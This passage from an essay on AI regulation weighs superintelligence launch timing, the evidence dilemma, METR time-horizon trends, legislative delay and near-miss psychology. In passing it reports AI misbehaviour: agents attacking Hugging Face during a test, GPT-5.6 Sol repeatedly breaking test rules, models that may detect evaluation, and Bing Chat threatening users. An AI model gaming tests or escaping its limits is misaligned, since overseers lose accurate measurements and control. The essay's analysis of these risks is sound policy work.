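With these numbers, the acceptable deployment risk is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%. Starting from a 10% danger, humanity should wait about 22 years. But most people alive today would die of something else long before an asteroid or a pandemic killed everyone. Someone who cares only about their own survival and has a 2.5% chance of dying each year should accept a deployment risk of up to 20%, so they would deploy at once, when the danger is 10%.

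Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the second point of view at length. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because people who put the gun down will still die. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

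(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The startling figure depends on four strong assumptions. The first is that the only choice is to launch now or never, so nobody can wait for a safer system. The second is that only people who already exist count, which leaves out their future children and all later generations. The third is that a success would defeat ageing. The fourth is that every year of life is worth the same, so a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certain 40 years.

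| Assumptions, with the same choice of now or never | Highest chance of universal death at which launching still pays |
|---|---|
| Success brings 1,400 years, and every year counts equally | 97% |
| Success brings only 60 years, because ageing continues | 33% |
| Success brings 1,400 years, but people discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life after success is twice as good | 72% |

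All of these are far above the 2.5% of the first example. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he also tries models in which extra years matter less to people who already have many. These models lead to somewhat more caution.

Bostrom reaches more moderate conclusions when he assumes people can choose when to launch. They should usually launch as soon as they can if the danger starts low, and typically wait a few years if it starts higher. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have the finished system to study, so he often recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

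This plan requires the finished system to be reasonably safe while people study it. Much of the concern about loss of control is about that period, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a release. The plan also needs a developer in a strong enough position to pause when the product is ready. Bostrom does warn that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom argues that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, does not want an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His reaction does not refute a calculation of life expectancy, but it shows that people may not want a government to maximise their expected years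 of life at a high risk of losing everything soon.

Bostrom himself limits this conclusion in a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he originally planned a second analysis that would aim to minimise existential risk, and that anyone choosing a date all things considered would need to include other factors. In 2003 he argued that if all possible future people count equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The value given to future generations can therefore change the answer from launching within a few years to waiting as long as it helps.

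In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers prosperity instead of lifespan. He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose it is worth six times as much at the start. That multiple rises as people get richer, because another 10% of consumption adds less to their lives relative to the value of being alive to enjoy what they already have.

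How soon society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be about 4%. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra income does.

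A government could defend a threshold of 1% or 30% without being wrong about AI, so better measurements will not settle where the threshold should be. They matter most to a government whose estimate of p is close to its own threshold.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts with the backing of 30 countries, named the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. Early action based on weak evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma: tying safeguards to new evidence of danger, and requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it.

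Transformer explains that direct evidence is awkward to ask for because the most convincing evidence would be an AI catastrophe, which nobody wants and which successful safety policy would prevent. It recommends if-then commitments, and suggests that people who ask for evidence but won't say how much would be enough may only want to avoid rules.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suspect that this is common. They compare current demands for evidence with those that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. At a 1965 congressional hearing on smoking, a cancer doctor said, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who helped a British tobacco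 company deny the danger of smoking before breaking with it, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but more was known about tobacco than is known about AI. The American Surgeon General had already reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. No comparable evidence shows that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Asking for more evidence was right in the case of saccharin, a sweetener that American regulators proposed to ban in 1977 because it gave rats cancer. Congress blocked the ban to allow more research and required a warning label instead. Later studies found that the effect in rats did not apply to people, and the label disappeared in 2000.

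A better argument in the paper is that the existing evidence is skewed. AI companies decide what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, in case an opponent obtains the document in a lawsuit. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, such as a model's crude insults, rather than its slow effects on society. Legislators can infer very little from a lack of published evidence if nobody has looked for a danger or a company has kept it secret.

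Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does for food companies. *Process* rules govern how they do it, as compulsory nutrition labels do. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner if that rule produces information.

They list 15 informative goals. Nine would make developers document which frontier systems they have, what those systems are for, the risks that they and independent assessors find, their plans for reducing those risks, how people use the systems after release, their security, their computing power, and how they could shut a system down. The other six would set up government institutes to study AI, give officials access to the documents and the public access to versions with secrets removed, let courts compare different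 developers' documents, require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and require prompt reports of incidents. In February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had adopted only the goal of a government institute. California's SB 53 has since added several of them for large developers in that state.

Process rules help those who want to wait even more than those who want to act, because they make it more likely that waiting will reveal something. In the example with s, raising the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 100% doubled the danger that society could tolerate while it waited. Opponents fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence.

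Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, which argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They objected that the article's milestones were too vague to act on, and that five of its authors had not disclosed their links to companies that regulation might affect. An undisclosed interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, though the argument may still be sound.

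The two sides have since moved closer. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group wrote that policy should be informed by evidence and also help to produce it. They supported pre-release testing, more disclosure by companies, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Most of these measures would fit easily among the 15 goals. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence a costly substantive rule needs, and how long legislators should collect it before they decide.

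Companies might also mislead regulators by flooding them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through written comments alone. Companies could still influence regulators in private meetings or by funding the research that commenters cite.

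### What each kind of evidence says about p

An observation should raise p only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is imaginary. Suppose somebody puts p at 5% and then learns of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If such an incident is three times as likely when advanced AI is truly dangerous, p should rise to about 14%. If it is equally likely either way, p should stay at 5%. The critics in Breakthrough Journal who blamed the attack on disabled safeguards were in effect arguing that it was equally likely either way. Incidents are good evidence that present systems sometimes escape their limits, but weaker evidence about whether a future system could defeat all human resistance, because none so far has required that ability.

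A lack of serious incidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth. The successes made it easier for engineers to disregard warnings about a fault that had been there all along.

Capability tests can rule out some dangers for a time, since a model that cannot plan a cyberattack will not carry one out. They can also expose very dangerous systems, but they are poor at telling moderate risks apart. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% risk would pass five such tests in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. One with a 20% risk would pass all five 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Five passes therefore almost rule out an 80% risk, but they do little to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. Real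 tests are even less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Surveys measure what experts believe, which is useful when nobody can measure the danger directly. The break-even rule uses the average probability, so a large minority of worried experts can matter more than a calm majority. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 25% or more. Even if all the others had answered zero, the average would have been above 6%, well over the 2.5% threshold in the first example. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most experts share, or the effect of a question's wording, so a survey gives good reason not to treat p as zero but little reason to prefer 6% to 3%.

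Theory is the only source of evidence that bears directly on systems that do not yet exist. It can identify which steps have to go wrong, as Tokson does when he multiplies three probabilities, but it rarely supplies the numbers. It is most valuable when its predictions can be checked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The ban was cheap, because manufacturers had other ways to make a spray, and Congress could have reversed it. The chemists could also test the reactions in a laboratory, but nobody can yet run a comparable experiment on a superintelligent system.

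## Whether trends will settle in time

Waiting for AI trends to settle works only if they settle early enough for governments to put a rule in force before AI becomes dangerous. Whether that is realistic depends on how fast AI improves and how long governments take to act.

### How much AI changes while a law is pending

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the *time horizon*. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months and the response lag is T months, the horizon grows during the lag by a factor of

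2^(T/d)

METR originally estimated d at about seven months for models since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026). Later estimates are mostly close to four months.

| Response lag | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
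| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 295 times |

A time horizon 64 times as long does not make a system 64 times as dangerous. Models with one-minute and one-hour horizons may be equally useless to somebody building a weapon, and a small gain after that might supply the one step the builder was missing. Legislators can use the formula to work out how outdated their evidence will be when a law takes effect, but not how much the hazard has grown.

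The formula also shows how early a trigger has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that systems become dangerous when their horizon reaches a working month (about 160 hours). With a lag of 24 months and a doubling time of four months, the trigger has to be 64 times lower, at 2.5 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-5 had a horizon of three hours on programming tasks when OpenAI released it in August 2025, so legislators would have had to start work around then.

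These figures assume that the doubling time stays the same. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect it to shrink, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should soon manage several months. Even a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over two years, especially if progress speeds up. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows more than 400-fold in 24 months instead of 64-fold. If each takes 10% longer, it grows about 30-fold.

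### How long governments take

Recent AI laws suggest that two years is a reasonable estimate of the lag, at least in America.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, as it applies to general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026, when officials gained the power to enforce it | 5 years and 3 months |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
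| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

European lawmakers had to rework the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. They agreed on a text in December 2023, then gave developers and officials more than two and a half years to prepare for enforcement. Lee gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon had grown more than 1,400-fold before anyone could enforce the Act against the developers of such models.

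The American laws in the table mainly require disclosure. A binding limit on development would face stronger opposition and might take longer. However, much of the delay in these laws came from political disagreement and deliberate grace periods, and a frightened legislature could avoid most of it. California, for example, lost about a year because its governor vetoed the first bill.

Governments moved much faster in 2020. Britain confirmed its first Covid-19 cases on 31 January, and the prime minister announced a lockdown 52 days later, on 23 March. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, though ministers could already order people to stay at home under a public health law from 1984. Italy's data protection authority also used existing law to act against ChatGPT in March 2023. Ten days after a leak of users' information, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and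 OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month.

Seven weeks was a quick response for a government, but slow compared with the spread of the virus. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later told members of Parliament that infections had been doubling every three to four days, and that locking down one week earlier would have at least halved the death toll. AI improves far more slowly. If its time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about a third during a 52-day lag.

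This is the best reply that people who want to wait can make. If a government can act within weeks, it can wait much longer for evidence. But the British government knew what a lockdown was and had police to enforce it, and no government is yet as well prepared to stop a training run. Some of the people who fear AI most also think that little time is left. Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine describes that date as unusually early even among people who worry about AI takeover.

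### No levelling-off so far

METR's measurements show no sign of a plateau, though they have become much less precise. METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range equal to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take longer than eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

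A few months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR could measure, as the newsletter Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then broke the tests' rules so often that METR could not score it reliably. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

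In November 2026, METR published an update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the update's tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

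The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a steadier trend. Epoch AI combines many tests into this single score, so it runs out of hard tasks more slowly than any one test. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every four months or slightly more, so the two measures roughly agree.

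AI systems' hacking ability has grown faster than expected. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that the length of hacking tasks these systems could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. It later shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and by May 2026 the newest models had exceeded the revised trend too.

### Is AI already speeding itself up?

A steady trend would end if AI systems did enough of the research to speed it up. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on this. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that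 faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The true figure could be well below 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates very little weight.

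Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have provided "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means that a legislature waiting for trends to settle has to trust someone else's claim that they have.

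Anthropic has promised specific precautions, including better protection against theft, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that its models had not reached this point (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but its reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

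The dispute is partly about arithmetic. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, just short of a doubling. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not do the assessment, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. The uncertainty is too wide to tell from the data whether the company has passed a threshold of exactly two.

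OpenAI's figures are more detailed and less alarming. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is about 17% above Epoch's 14, although the two figures cover different periods. METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution to research directly, by letting six models each spend up to $10,000 on speeding up a small training program that volunteers had been improving for two years. The best two made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR roughly estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would have made the program about 4% faster. The test used models from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones might do better.

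### Tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks all the famous charts overstate what AI can do. Using records of how staff at Google and OpenAI use AI in their research, he calculates that models complete real tasks with 80% success only if the tasks take up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those charts would predict, so the gap is widening.

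Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project may do the same task up to ten times faster. But this difference would not explain a gap that keeps growing. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the doubling time were four months, legislators would gain only about 20 months. Naam's claim about the growth rate therefore matters much more for regulation than his claim about the present gap.

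OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some evidence on each side. From March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the horizon for fairly unreliable work more than doubled in seven months. The horizon for reliable work, the measure Naam prefers, grew much less.

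OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder tasks, the figures understate progress. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Which time horizon matters depends on the danger. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon matters more for a company that wants to replace its researchers, because it needs reliable work. The 50% horizon matters more for hacking, because a hacker can try again after each failure. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, succeed at least once 97% of the time. It is also easier to train a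 model to hack because success is easy to check automatically. Naam's evidence is therefore a better reason to expect slow self-improvement than to expect slow growth in cyberattacks.

### Why nobody can see a plateau coming

No exponential trend lasts forever. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the price tripled every year, it would pass $700 billion in six years, and investors might refuse to pay long before that. Companies can also get a one-time gain by moving computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share once it takes up most of the budget. People have good reasons to expect AI to level off, but they can't tell from the existing data when it will.

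Growth towards a limit typically follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly identical to an exponential at first. In the example below, the time horizon starts at one hour and initially doubles every four months. It either grows without limit or approaches a ceiling of 10,000 or 1,000 hours. (A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.)

| Months from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
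|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 250 hours | 204 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 929 hours | 506 hours |
| 48 | 4,096 hours | 2,906 hours | 804 hours |

After two years the three curves differ by about 6%, much less than METR's margin of error for a single model. The lowest curve becomes clearly distinguishable from the others only around month 40, when it has already reached half its ceiling. If a horizon of 200 hours is dangerous, models reach it eight months before anyone can be confident that progress is slowing.

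Estimating the ceiling is even harder. Suppose an analyst knows the starting point and the early doubling time exactly, and has one reading from month 24. A reading of 57 hours implies a ceiling of about 510 hours. A reading of 60 implies about 950, 63 implies nearly 4,000, and 64 implies no ceiling. Whether AI appears to stop at three months of human work or at two years therefore depends on errors of a few per cent. Real analysts also have to estimate the early doubling time, which makes the ceiling still more uncertain.

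Progress can also resume after one method plateaus if engineers find another. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that ever larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model two months earlier, and the index soon rose faster than before. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who work on the International AI Safety Report, found that most of the gains in 2025 did not need larger training runs (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). So much had changed that they had to publish an update nine months after the first edition. Computer chips also kept improving for decades as engineers found new methods. Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling held up for more than 50 years (*How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Indian Express).

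Outsiders also see the trend late, because the acceleration at Anthropic shows mainly in models it has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who charts only the public models could reasonably see a jump at Mythos but otherwise no change of pace.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, they predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes how many confident claims about what AI could not do quickly turned out to be false. He concludes that legislators cannot count on AI's limits staying fixed, because AI may soon be able to do almost anything a person can.

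Even specialists who know this history repeat the mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March the latest model had reached 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. If Faisal's report of a working week is right, the horizon has since reached about 40 hours. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

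Predictions about the wider world have more often been too optimistic. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In 2019 Musk predicted a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest also overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems resist deliberate deception, although they had badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

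*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, looks too slow or too fast, depending on the measure. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate for Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule for AI-assisted research. Naam finds that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because the scenario required a guess about how quickly good test scores would turn into useful work. Its critics and defenders have mostly disagreed about that guess.

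Given this record, forecasters who give a narrow range of dates are probably overconfident, and so are those who expect the technology to settle by a particular year.

### Which kind of settling could come first

A steady rate of progress is the easiest kind of stability to get. Progress on the ECI has been roughly steady since 2024, so a government that has been waiting for this kind of stability has no reason to wait longer.

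Experts are unlikely to agree in time. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI published its own figures 13 days later. People who feared an intelligence explosion found support in METR's figures, while doubters found it in OpenAI's. More data from companies would narrow the disagreement but would not settle it for systems that nobody has built.

The technology could settle into a lasting form, which detailed rules need most, before it reaches a dangerous level if Naam is right about slow progress in real work or if investment runs out. That form would have to last about two years to be useful, because a legislature takes that long to write and enforce a law. If AI systems did more of the research, methods would probably change more often, so such stability is least likely in the future that worries people most. Even if the technology did settle, legislators could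 not be sure of it until well afterwards. A government that counts on it settling can limit the harm from being wrong by preparing emergency powers it could use within weeks, but it would have to pass the law granting them while the technology is still changing.

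## Whether near misses and warnings lead to action

Governments are more likely to grant themselves emergency powers after a frightening event. People who want to wait rely on this reaction, expecting politicians and companies to act once the danger is visible. People who want restraint now often expect instead that a society that survives a gamble will think the gamble safer and take it again. Experiments and history can test both expectations.

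### How a lucky escape changes judgement

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, escaped disaster by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

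In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable dust storm, knowing that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half of them also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew the same odds, so Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the danger feel smaller without changing participants' estimates of it.

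Some of this boldness may have been reasonable. Suppose a driver initially thinks the risk from each storm is equally likely to be 40% or 5%. After the rover survives three storms, her estimate for the next one should fall from 22.5% to about 12%. The participants also had only an imaginary rover to lose. The experiment shows a tendency in individuals, which a company's safety engineers and lawyers might correct.

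In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. They found that people grow complacent if a near miss looks like proof that they can cope, and more careful if it shows how close they came to disaster. For example, a homeowner whose house has survived three hurricanes may decide not to buy insurance, but she may change her mind if the last one dropped a tree where her car is usually parked. The effect of an AI incident may therefore depend on whether people describe it as proof that the safeguards worked or as a disaster that nearly happened.

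### Disasters with a hidden threshold

AI companies in a race may all understand the danger and still leave it to the others to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem with a game. Ten players each held ten €0.10 chips and ten €1 chips, and could give any of them to a common fund. Every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each player. If the players gave fewer than 150 chips in total, each of them lost €15.

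Players who know the threshold have good reason to contribute their share. If the other nine have given 15 chips each, the tenth can give 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Once the fund is in that range, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver. With the €0.05 payment, the giver gets back only €0.20 of the €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten would do better if everybody gave everything. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each player gains by holding back but all are worse off when everyone does.

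Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided disaster, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the threshold. Before paying, players could propose a target and pledge an amount. When the threshold was uncertain, they pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

A little uncertainty about the threshold did not prevent cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that players would cooperate when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and stop abruptly once it passed a certain width, and their experiment supported this. With the payoffs above, a player gains from giving a €1 chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

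If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows where the thresholds in AI lie, the range of possible thresholds is very wide. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to nearly zero, and the prospects for AI look no better. Governments could instead agree on a capability trigger, so that every company would know where the line is. But unlike crossing the threshold in the game, crossing an agreed line would not in itself bring disaster, so the agreement would need penalties.

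Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of companies worth a trillion dollars. The students also knew that a threshold existed and how likely it was to be at each position, while AI developers know neither. Nobody in the game could force the others to pay, whereas a government can force every company in its territory to comply. The experiment is therefore better evidence about voluntary promises and treaties than about national laws.

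### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed safety rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to their schedule. When seals came back scorched, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually gets used to something it would once have treated as a warning.

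On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged this advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers could not prove that cold had caused the seal damage on earlier flights, partly because they had compared only the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged flights too. It found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the twenty warmer ones.

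After the first disaster, NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint, but its managers still treated near misses as successes. Foam from the fuel tank kept hitting later shuttles, and managers came to regard this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed seven more astronauts.

### How airlines learned

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

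In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry. Pilots and air traffic controllers who report their own honest mistakes get protection from most penalties. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons. The regulator can't use the reports to find culprits, so people have less reason to keep quiet.

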